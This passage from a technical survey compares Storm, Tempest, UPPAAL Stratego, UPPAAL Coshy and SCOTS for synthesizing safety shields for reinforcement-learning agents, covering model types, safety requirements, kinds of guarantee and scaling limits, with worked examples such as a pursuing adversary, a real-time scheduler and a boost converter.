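SCOTS uses abstraction-based control, which replaces a continuous system with a finite grid, solves a game on the grid, and applies the result to the real system. In the first version of their paper, Corsi and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to use this approach for shields.

The grid-based shields developed at Aalborg came earlier. The 2023 shield computed with JuliaReach had the guaranteed successors of abstraction-based control, but most of the others from that year relied on sampling and arguably lacked them. Brorholt and colleagues also acknowledged the connection to the control literature in their 2024 paper on changing coordinates, which cites a textbook on symbolic control and two papers by the developers of MASCOT.

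The claim was therefore wrong in its general form, and the revised version removes it and cites the 2024 paper. The method for combining shields at run time is more likely to be new. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that similar combinations exist for more general games, but they found no earlier work on shields whose safe set changes during operation.

No published work appears to use SCOTS itself as a shield for a learning agent. The nearest case is the one above, which uses a descendant of its code. The examples on TUM's *Case Studies* page include a real Khepera IV robot, but the SCOTS controller drives it by itself.

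The theory allows SCOTS to be used for shielding, since its invariance controller already has the right form. The more likely obstacles are computation time and inconvenience. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) described finite abstractions for shielding as typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyze, and reported that automatic abstraction tools often needed hours even for simple systems with four variables. For systems with two or three variables, the remaining obstacle is mostly the work of deriving a growth bound and connecting a C++ program from 2017 to a Python training loop.

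## Which environments each tool can represent

The table compares the models that each tool accepts when the goal is a shield. Some of the programs accept more for other purposes.

| | Storm | Tempest | UPPAAL Stratego | UPPAAL Coshy | SCOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | discrete | discrete | discrete, plus clocks | discrete and continuous, on a grid | continuous, on a grid |
| Time | steps, or exponentially distributed delays | steps | real-valued clocks | continuous, with choices at regular or irregular intervals | continuous, with choices at fixed intervals |
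| Chance | known probabilities, or ranges | known probabilities | every outcome counts as possible | random samples | bounded disturbance |
| Hostile actors | only with a risk threshold of 0 | yes, taking turns | yes | only moves that occur in simulation | bounded disturbance |
| Partial observation | yes | no | normally no | no | bounded measurement error |
| State storage | explicit or BDD | explicit | zones | table of cells or decision tree | sparse tables or BDD |
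| Route to a learning agent | stormpy and the user's own code | Gymnasium wrappers in tempestpy | built-in learning or exported file | built-in learning or exported file | C++ or MATLAB lookup |

Few environments match a column exactly, so the user usually has to leave something out or replace it. Some simplifications only make the shield more cautious, but others make it allow unsafe actions, and the tool gives no warning.

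### A grid world with a pursuing adversary

Tempest can represent, for example, a factory floor with 400 free cells, some of them slippery, where an agent collects parts while a hostile robot hunts it. The only simplification is that the agent and the robot take turns to move. The model needs both positions and whose turn it is, which gives 400 · 400 · 2 = 320,000 states.

UPPAAL Stratego can also represent the chase, using integers for the positions and uncontrollable edges for the robot's moves. But its safe strategy ignores probabilities, so it keeps the agent off every cell where a single slip could be fatal.

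Storm needs probabilities for the robot's moves. If the robot patrols a fixed route of 24 steps, the model only records the agent's cell and the robot's place on the route, so it has 9,600 states. The shield is also less restrictive, since it lets the agent walk right behind the robot. But the calculated risks are invalid if the robot ever leaves its route. Pranger and Könighofer avoided this problem by modeling their patrolling adversary as a hunter, which made the shield block more actions.

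Users who know the probabilities only roughly can give Storm an interval MDP, which replaces each exact probability with a range. A tutorial by Volk et al. (2026) demonstrates this. For example, if the agent slips with a probability between 3% and 8%, a cautious user calculates the risk using the most harmful value in that range.

A second hunter multiplies the number of position combinations by 400. Computing one shield per hunter and allowing only the actions that both shields permit would avoid this growth, but it can leave the agent trapped between the hunters, as with the separate obstacle shields in the section on SCOTS.

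### A scheduler with real-time deadlines

Here the agent decides what a processor does next. It can start video jobs, which run for 2 to 4 milliseconds without interruption. Brake-control jobs arrive 20 to 25 milliseconds apart. Each runs for 3 milliseconds and must finish within 6 milliseconds of its arrival.

UPPAAL Stratego can solve this problem exactly. Suppose no brake job is waiting and the agent starts a video job t milliseconds after the last brake job arrived. The processor may be busy until t + 4, so a brake job that arrives in the meantime may not finish until t + 7. The next brake job can arrive as early as 20 and would then have to finish by 26, so the agent may start a video job only if t ≤ 19. After that, it has to leave the processor idle until the next brake job arrives.

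To use Storm or Tempest, the user divides time into ticks. Norman and Parker did this for PRISM models, and their case studies include task and network scheduling. The three clocks for the last arrival, the video job and the brake job have at most 26 · 5 · 7 = 910 combinations of values with ticks of 1 millisecond, and at most 251 · 41 · 61 = 627,751 with ticks of 0.1 milliseconds.

Coarse ticks are safe only if the user rounds job times up. If video jobs take up to 3.4 milliseconds, rounding up to 4 gives the limit of 19 again, although the true limit is 19.6. Rounding down to 3 would make every start look safe, because 3 + 3 milliseconds exactly meets the deadline.

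This work lets the user take probabilities into account. For example, if a video job takes longer than 3 milliseconds only once in 10,000 runs, Tempest can calculate the risk of starting one late, while Stratego's safe strategy always assumes the longest duration.

Storm's own continuous-time models work well for random breakdowns, but they cannot express a hard deadline such as "at most 4 milliseconds". According to Storm's documentation, delays in these models follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. A job that takes 1 millisecond on average would take longer than 4 milliseconds with a probability of e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%.

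Coshy could handle the scheduler too, but its answer would be statistical rather than exact. SCOTS is a poor fit because jobs arrive and finish between its fixed sampling times.

### A vehicle with known dynamics and a bounded disturbance

This is the kind of problem SCOTS was made for, and its shield holds against every disturbance within the limit that the user sets.

Choosing the limit can be difficult. If gusts of wind follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them exceed a limit of three standard deviations, and the guarantee does not cover those gusts. Over 1,000 independent steps, the probability of at least one such gust is about 93%. A limit of five standard deviations reduces this probability to about 0.06%, but it also enlarges the set of possible successors, so the shield blocks more actions. Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees are generally not achievable when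 disturbances are unbounded.

Coshy accepts unbounded random disturbances, so the user does not have to choose a limit. But extreme disturbances, such as strong gusts, rarely occur in its simulations, so the shield may ignore them. In effect, the number of simulations sets a limit that the user does not know.

UPPAAL Stratego's exact method would need an integer approximation of the vehicle's position, with a safety margin, as in the cruise-control example. Tempest would need a finite game, which a user could build by writing the successors that SCOTS calculates into a Tempest model as an opponent's choices. The model could also include known probabilities, such as a sensor's 1-in-1,000 chance of failing at each step.

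SCOTS can also represent some hostile actors as disturbances. In open space, a model of a vehicle fleeing a pursuer can track only their relative position and treat the pursuer's velocity as a disturbance limited by its top speed. This reduces the number of position variables from four to two. The reduction doesn't work if there are walls, because the vehicle's absolute position then matters too.

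### An agent with a camera and no model of its dynamics

None of the tools can shield an agent that sees only images and has no model of how its actions change its environment. Krasowski and colleagues state more generally that provably safe reinforcement learning requires a model covering everything relevant to safety. Without one, developers are left with methods such as penalties, which teach the agent to avoid danger only after it has encountered some.

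The images cannot serve as the model's states because there are too many possible images. A 64 × 64 grayscale image with 256 brightness levels has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴. Someone therefore has to supply a model with a few meaningful variables, such as a robot's position and speed, and a state estimator that works out their values from the images.

Coshy requires the least modeling. It can call external C code, so users may be able to supply an existing simulator instead of writing equations. The simulator must be able to start from any state Coshy specifies, and its state space must be small enough to cover with a grid.

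*Online Strategy Synthesis for Safe and Optimized Control of Steerable Needles* (2021) treats needle steering as a timed game with partial information. The method computes strategies online rather than only in advance, because a fixed model never represents the real system completely.

Scarbro and Mangal build a shield that uses the estimator's error rates, measured on labeled images. They start from a shield that assumes the true state is visible. Any method can produce this original shield, so a table from Tempest could in principle serve. The new shield allows an action only if the original would allow it with at least a chosen probability under every probability distribution over states that fits the measured rates and the agent's history.

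For example, suppose the original shield allows a taxiing aircraft to turn right everywhere except at the edge of the taxiway, and the user requires at least a 95% probability that an action is acceptable. If the probability of being at the edge is between 2% and 8%, the probability that turning right is acceptable could be as low as 92%, so the shield blocks the turn. A shield that used a single estimate of 4% would allow it.

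These error rates are estimated separately for each state, so they remain valid if a new policy takes the aircraft to different places. Fog is a bigger problem because it can change the rates, and the guarantee fails if they leave the measured ranges. The method also assumes that the dynamics are known exactly, so it doesn't address this agent's uncertainty about them.

### Two results for a boost converter

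A boost converter raises a direct voltage by repeatedly storing energy in a coil and releasing it. The controller operates the switch and has to keep the voltage and current within limits. Both SCOTS and Coshy have published results for such a circuit:

| | SCOTS, 2016 | Coshy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | two modes, each with linear equations in two variables | outcomes with large random variation |
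| Work for each cell and action | one trajectory and a growth bound | 20 simulations from every sample point |
| Computing time | 18.1 s for the abstraction, 75.4 s for synthesis | 1,430 s for 136,800 cells |
| Safety | proof, barring numerical errors | no failure in 10,000 runs |

SCOTS took 93.5 seconds in total, about a fifteenth of Coshy's time, but the times are not directly comparable because the two tools solved different models on different grids. Coshy also had to repeat its simulations because the outcomes were random, and only SCOTS provides a proof.

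Computing time depends heavily on the settings, even with a single method. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues tested Coshy's forerunner on a converter that turns 10 volts into 15 and must stay within half a volt of the target. The time ranged from 41 seconds for 310,000 cells to 79 minutes for 7 million. The fastest run took less than half as long as SCOTS, but it produced a shield only because two samples per dimension had missed some transitions.

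The number of cells also doesn't reliably predict how long synthesis takes. The bouncing ball's grid had ten times as many cells as the converter's, but Coshy computed the ball's shield in less than a sixth of the time because it simulated each of the ball's sample points only once.

Rungger and Zamani's comparison is fairer because they ran SCOTS and the older tool Pessoa on the same converter and the same type of processor. Pessoa took 544 or 1,026 seconds, depending on the type of abstraction. A similar test of SCOTS and Coshy would need the same equations, limits and disturbances, and a grid fine enough for both.

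### How quickly grids grow

A grid with 100 cells per dimension has 100² = 10⁴ cells in two dimensions and 100⁶ = 10¹² in six. A drone's position and velocity alone require six dimensions, three for each. A table with one byte per cell of the six-dimensional grid would take up a terabyte.

Computing the table is an even bigger obstacle. For the ball, Coshy ran about 59,000 simulations per second. With three samples per dimension, each six-dimensional cell has 3⁶ = 729 sample points, so two actions would require about 1.5 · 10¹⁵ simulations. At the same speed, this would take nearly 800 years. A thousandfold increase in speed would allow only one and a half more dimensions at 100 cells each, even before counting the extra samples.

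Users therefore choose coarser grids for larger systems. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) describes an aircraft by its altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass, and uses about 10,000 cells, or an average of about ten intervals per variable.

A grid that is too coarse may produce no useful shield. In the 2023 cruise-control experiment, a grid with 190,000 cells classified the initial state as unsafe. Halving the cell width in all three dimensions produced a working shield, but raised the number of cells to 1.5 million and the computing time from 2 minutes to 13. Better coordinates can reduce the number of cells, as they did for the ball. Brorholt and colleagues also point to work on ellipsoidal cells, which let a program compute cells only where it needs them.

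### Continuous actions and a finite shield

All of these tools compute shields for a finite list of actions, but many agents output numbers, such as a steering angle of 0.13. One solution is to give the agent the same list. The hypersonic aircraft has five angles of attack and four throttle settings, which makes 20 actions. *How to discretize continuous state-action spaces in Q-learning* (2024) goes further and runs the learning algorithm on the abstraction, with one spacing for states and another for inputs.

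The agent then cannot make fine adjustments, and long lists of actions take a lot of computation. A robot arm with six joints and five settings per joint has 15,625 actions, and the tool has to evaluate each of them in every cell.

The other solution is to let the agent output any number and have a post-shield replace it with the nearest allowed input. Suppose the available steering angles are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the shield blocks 0 because there is an obstacle straight ahead. An output of 0.05 becomes 0.2, and an output of −0.05 becomes −0.2, so a tiny change in the output can change which side the vehicle passes on. If the output wavers around 0, the vehicle may zigzag toward the obstacle until the shield allows only one side. This is still safe because the vehicle executes only actions that the shield allows. It would not be safe to execute 0.05 just because it lies between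 two allowed angles.

"Nearest" also needs a sensible definition. For the robot that Corsi and colleagues simulated, a program that used the ordinary distance between inputs would select a switch from full speed forward to full speed in reverse (a distance of 0.8) over a two-step change in turning rate (a distance of 1), so the two inputs need rescaling first. Actions such as "brake" and "call for help" may have no meaningful distance between them.

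Replacing outputs can also make learning harder. All outputs between 0.1 and 0.3 lead to the same steering angle and reward, so the agent gets no information about which way to adjust. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They study convex sets of safe actions, which have no gaps, so safe outputs pass through unchanged and only unsafe ones are aliased. With a finite list of actions, aliasing affects safe outputs too.

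A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the agent's output and the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues report that such penalties often work better than constant ones or none, because they indicate which way the agent should change its output. But when the executed action must come from a finite list, the penalty also applies to harmless rounding and draws the agent toward the listed values.

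Some learning algorithms instead improve the policy by calculating how the executed action changes with the agent's output. This cannot work with a finite list of actions, because the executed action stays the same until the output crosses the midpoint between two of them, where it jumps.

With SCOTS, the user can avoid the rounding by treating each listed input as a small range. In the incubator example, the user could list 11 heater settings, 0.2 apart, and let each represent all settings within 0.1 of it. The difference between the listed setting and the real one counts as extra disturbance, which raises the limit w from 0.05 to 0.15. For the cell at 1.2 with the heater off, the interval of possible temperatures grows from [0.648, 0.808] to [0.608, 0.848], which still touches the same two cells. The shield can therefore approve every setting from 0 to 0.1 in that cell, and the incubator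 can use the agent's exact output.

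## Which safety requirements each tool accepts and what it guarantees

A tool may be able to represent an environment but not accept the agent's safety requirement. All five tools handle invariants, such as a limit on the water level in a tank, but they differ in which other requirements they accept. In the table, "shield" means the tool returns the allowed actions, and "values" means it returns probabilities or averages from which the user has to build a shield.

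| Requirement | Storm | Tempest | UPPAAL Stratego | UPPAAL Coshy | SCOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave a safe set | values | shield | shield | shield | shield |
| Limit the probability of harm, with or without a step limit | values | shield | no | no | no |
| Reach a goal and avoid danger on the way | values | values | one action per state | no | controller that blocks detours |
| Keep a long-run average low | values | post-shield | no | no | no |

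Coshy has the strictest format because the safety property in its query must start with `A[]`, which denotes an invariant. *Optimal Symbolic Controllers Determinization for BDD storage* (2018) lists invariance and reachability as the types of requirement that SCOTS supports natively. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Frequency Regulation Utilising Electric Vehicles* (2020) adds reach-avoid, which requires reaching a target while avoiding obstacles.

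The gaps in the table are smaller than they look, because users can rewrite many other rules as invariants.

### Rules about the past

Suppose a pump fills a tank, and after every switch it must keep its new setting for the next three steps. This is a safety requirement, because a finite run is enough to show a violation. It is not an invariant on the water level and pump setting, because whether the pump may switch also depends on when it last switched.

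The usual remedy is to add memory to the model. A counter c records how many more steps the pump must keep its setting. Switching sets c to 3, and each step without a switch lowers it by 1 until it reaches 0. The rule then depends only on the current state, because the pump may switch only when c = 0. With 100 water levels and two pump settings, the original model has 200 states. The counter has four values, so the new model has up to 800. Storm and Tempest normally build only the reachable states, so the actual number may be lower.

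In PRISM, the counter is an ordinary variable:

```
module memory
  on : bool init false;
  c  : [0..3] init 0;
  [keep]   true -> (c'=max(c-1,0));
  [switch] c=0  -> (c'=3) & (on'=!on);
endmodule
```

PRISM modules synchronize on actions with the same name, so a second module with its own `keep` and `switch` commands can update the water level in the same step. The model has no `switch` action while c is above 0, so the program that connects the shield to the agent must treat a missing action as blocked.

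UPPAAL users can write the same counter as an integer or use a clock y. Each switch resets y to 0, and the guard `y>=3` prevents the next switch until three time units have passed. For Stratego, a clock avoids listing the counter's values one by one, but adding it to a model that already has two clocks enlarges each zone's matrix from nine numbers to sixteen. For Coshy, the counter or clock must be part of the grid. Otherwise, a counter that starts at 0 would make the pump appear free to switch in every simulation.

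SCOTS has no discrete variables, so the user adds one grid dimension for the setting and another for the counter, with cells of width 1 centered on whole numbers. The growth bound in these dimensions should be 0, because only the centers occur. The `post` function can forbid an early switch by sending the system outside the grid, which makes SCOTS treat the action as unavailable. Alternatively, the user can write a program that copies the finished transitions for each combination of setting and counter value and connects the copies.

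The counter also lets the tool account for future inflow. If the pump adds up to 2 liters per step, switching it on commits the tank to four steps of inflow, or up to 8 liters. To keep the level below 100, the shield must therefore block switching on above 91 liters. Alshiekh and colleagues got a limit of 93 for their tank because their formula counts the step in which the pump is switched as one of the three. Their version only needs a counter from 0 to 2, which would explain why their game has 602 states. Two settings, three counter values and 100 levels make 600, and they add one state for failures and one for behavior that the model excludes.

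In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues handled a similar rule for an industrial oil pump that must stay off for two seconds after it stops. When the oil level is low, their shield keeps the pump running, because the tank could run dry before the pump may restart. This model had more dimensions than their others, and its shield took the longest to compute, up to 5 hours and 23 minutes for 1.1 million cells.

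Limits on speed and acceleration also depend on the past. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) calculate speed and acceleration from successive positions. If a car was at position 10, is now at 14 and moves to 16, its speed falls from 4 to 2, so its acceleration is −2. If the car may not brake harder than this, it cannot stop before 16. A wall at 15 therefore makes position 14 a losing state at this speed, although the car has not hit anything yet.

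Checking an acceleration limit requires three consecutive positions. On a road with 100 positions, storing all three takes up to 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations. Cano and colleagues store only the previous and current positions, which takes up to 10,000 combinations, because the shield is already checking the third, the next position. They prove that a limit on the k-th derivative requires k stored states, including the current one. If there is also a speed limit, their algorithm can solve that first and discard every combination that breaks it. Users of the five tools have to add the earlier positions to the model themselves.

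### Horizons and deadlines

A counter can also express a deadline. If the agent must finish within 30 steps, the invariant is that it never reaches step 30 unfinished. The counter runs from 0 to 30, so it makes the model up to 31 times larger.

A step limit in a Storm or Tempest property does not replace this counter. The shield uses the same table at every step, so `F<=30` always means within 30 steps of the current step and never sets a fixed deadline.

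A moving horizon is often better for limits on the probability of harm, because an unlimited horizon can make all actions look equally unsafe, as in Pac-Man. If a drone has an unavoidable risk of 0.1% in every step, its total risk is about 2% over 20 steps but 100% over an unlimited future. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the mission length, the expected battery life or the time that an emergency procedure needs.

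They also show how memory could limit the total risk, which a threshold on single actions does not do. In their example, a risky action fails with probability 0.1, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may take the risky action only once. A probabilistic shield allows it in every step, which can raise the total risk to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. One extra bit that records whether the agent has already taken the action would prevent this and at most double the model's size. In general, such strategies are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they block actions because of earlier risks that caused no harm.

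### Requirements that something eventually happens

No finite run can violate the requirement that a drone eventually reach its destination, because the drone might still arrive later. Könighofer and colleagues use the standard term "liveness property" for such requirements.

A liveness property generally has no single most permissive strategy. For example, if a drone must eventually fly to its destination, a strategy can let it wait any finite number of times first, and another strategy can allow one more wait. But a strategy that always allows waiting fails, because the drone might never leave. Safety games do have a most permissive strategy, because if two strategies both keep the system in the winning region, a strategy that allows the actions of both also keeps it there, and safety requires nothing more.

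Probabilities do not solve the problem. Storm can calculate the highest probability of reaching an exit without a crash:

```
Pmax=? [ !"crash" U "exit" ]
```

U stands for "until". If the drone can always fly safely to the exit later, waiting leaves this probability at 1, so a shield based on it would let the drone wait at every step. UPPAAL's `A[ safe W goal ]` uses a weaker "until" that does not require the agent to reach the goal. This makes it a safety requirement, but it also allows the drone to wait forever.

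A shield for liveness therefore needs another method. A deadline turns the goal into a safety requirement, but the user has to choose the deadline. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that only keeps the agent out of dead ends, such as an empty battery far from the destination. It relies on the agent to keep exploring, as do similar shields for partially observable models, but many users turn off random exploration after training. Corsi and colleagues mention more sophisticated controllers that do not depend on the current state alone. For example, if a drone keeps returning to the same place, such a controller could require that it also keeps leaving toward the destination.

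### Three kinds of guarantee

Each guarantee depends on the model, but in different ways:

| Guarantee | Tools | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Certain within the model | Stratego, SCOTS, and Storm or Tempest with a threshold of 0 and no step limit | The model contains every move the environment can make. For SCOTS, the growth bound and disturbance limit must also hold. |
| Bounded probability within the model | Storm, Tempest | The transition probabilities are correct, and the solver's error is small. |
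| Statistical evidence | Coshy | The simulator behaves like the real system, and later runs resemble the tested ones. |

All three also need a correct translation function if the agent's observations differ from the model's states.

A guarantee that the agent will certainly stay safe holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as its transitions are right, but a bound on the probability of harm may not. Suppose a shield allows actions with a risk of up to 0.5%, and one action causes harm only if the agent slips twice in a row. If the model puts the probability of slipping at 5%, the calculated risk is 0.25%, so the shield allows the action even if the agent really slips 10% of the time and the true risk is 1%.

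The bounded guarantee covers single actions, while the statistical guarantee covers complete runs, such as the 10,000 runs of the bouncing ball. The statistical guarantee holds only for the policy that produced those runs.

A stronger guarantee can also leave the agent with no permitted actions. JuliaReach found a safe strategy for the bouncing ball with cells 0.01 wide, but not with cells 0.02 wide. On the coarser grid, the sampled shield that Brorholt and colleagues computed let the player choose freely between hitting and waiting in most of the winning region, and it did not fail in tests. The success on the finer grid shows that JuliaReach's calculation on the coarser one was too cautious, though it does not prove the sampled shield safe.

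### What happens between two decisions

An agent can be safe at every decision and still cause an accident in between, so it matters which moments a tool checks.

Storm and Tempest check only the states that the user has modeled. For example, two robots that swap places in a narrow aisle in a single step would collide on the way, but the model shows them in different cells before and after. An MDP that moves both robots at once therefore needs an extra rule that treats a swap as a collision. A turn-based Tempest game doesn't need this rule, because the robot that moves first enters a cell that the other still occupies.

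UPPAAL Stratego checks clocks and integers at every moment, because its zones include all clock values that occur while time passes. At the railway crossing, for example, it checks a train that arrives at minute 10.37 as well as one that arrives at minute 10. It does not do this for quantities the user has replaced with a stand-in, such as the distance between the two cars.

Coshy detects an overflow between two decisions only if the model has an error location for it. The user can give the tank's normal location the limit `level<=100` and add an uncontrollable edge with the guard `level>=100` from there to a location called Overflow. The simulation must then take this edge when the level reaches 100, and because Overflow has no outgoing edges, the violation is still visible at the next decision.

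SCOTS can also miss safety violations between samples. *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017) describes its models as representing the sampled behavior of a continuous system, so the guarantee applies only at the sampling instants. A car with a speed of 2 and a sampling time of 0.3 travels 0.6 between samples, so it could start just in front of a wall 0.2 thick and end well behind it. SCOTS would classify both positions as safe and allow the action.

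A margin around the obstacles prevents this. Every point on the car's path is at most half the distance traveled, or 0.3, from the nearer of the two samples. If the user extends the wall by 0.3 on each side, two safe samples guarantee that the car did not touch the wall between them. A shorter sampling time would allow a smaller margin. But if the car moves only a fraction of a cell per step, uncertainty about its position within the cell makes the calculated successors less precise, and the shield may block more actions.

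### Temporal logic with arithmetic

Some rules combine time with numbers that have no fixed range or grid. For example, whenever an input x is below 10, the next output y must be above 9, and whenever x is at least 10, y must be at most x. None of the five tools accepts such a rule directly. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024, presented at AAAI 2025) describes a method that accepts such rules.

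Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of events by combining true-or-false variables with operators such as "always" and "next". LTL modulo theories replaces these variables with statements from a mathematical theory, such as comparisons between integers or real numbers.

In the example, the environment chooses an integer x, and the agent responds with an integer y. Suppose x is 5 and then 10. At the second step, y must be above 9 because of the previous input and at most 10 because of the current one, so only 10 is safe. If the agent proposes 11, the shield changes it to 10.

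To compute the shield, the program groups the infinitely many values of x by which responses they allow. The rule contains the three comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x.

| Input | Groups of possible outputs |
|---|---|
| x ≥ 10 | y ≤ 9; 10 ≤ y ≤ x; y > x |
| x = 9 | y ≤ 9; y ≥ 10 |
| x ≤ 8 | y ≤ x; x < y ≤ 9; y ≥ 10 |

All outputs in a group make the same comparisons true, so a standard solver for finite games can work with the groups instead of the numbers. When the agent runs, the shield finds the row for x and checks whether the agent's output belongs to a safe group. If it does not, an arithmetic solver finds a number that does, and it can pick the one closest to the agent's output.

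Rodríguez and colleagues offer two versions. One allows every safe group, while the other allows only one group at each step, which blocks more outputs but is faster to compute. The agent may still have plenty of choice within that one group, because a group can contain infinitely many numbers. A further shortcut treats inputs of 8 or less as 9. The shield remains safe but loses the middle group, so for x = 0 it may replace a harmless output of 2.

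The newer method was compared with one that Wu and colleagues published in 2019, using the 13 specifications from that work. The newer method took 0.157 milliseconds on average to produce a corrected number, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for the older one. Choosing the number closest to the agent's proposal raised the newer method's average to about 0.171 milliseconds. These times are short enough for most robots, but the comparison did not measure how well an agent learns under the shield.

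The method does not yet handle probabilities. Each comparison also uses values from a single step, so a rule that y may change by at most 2 per step would need the previous y as an extra input. Cano and colleagues' method handles such limits directly, but only when there are finitely many states.

A small change to a rule can also make a shield impossible. If y had to be above 10 after a low input, there would be no safe output when x was 5 and then 10. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) is about explaining to users why no shield exists in such cases.
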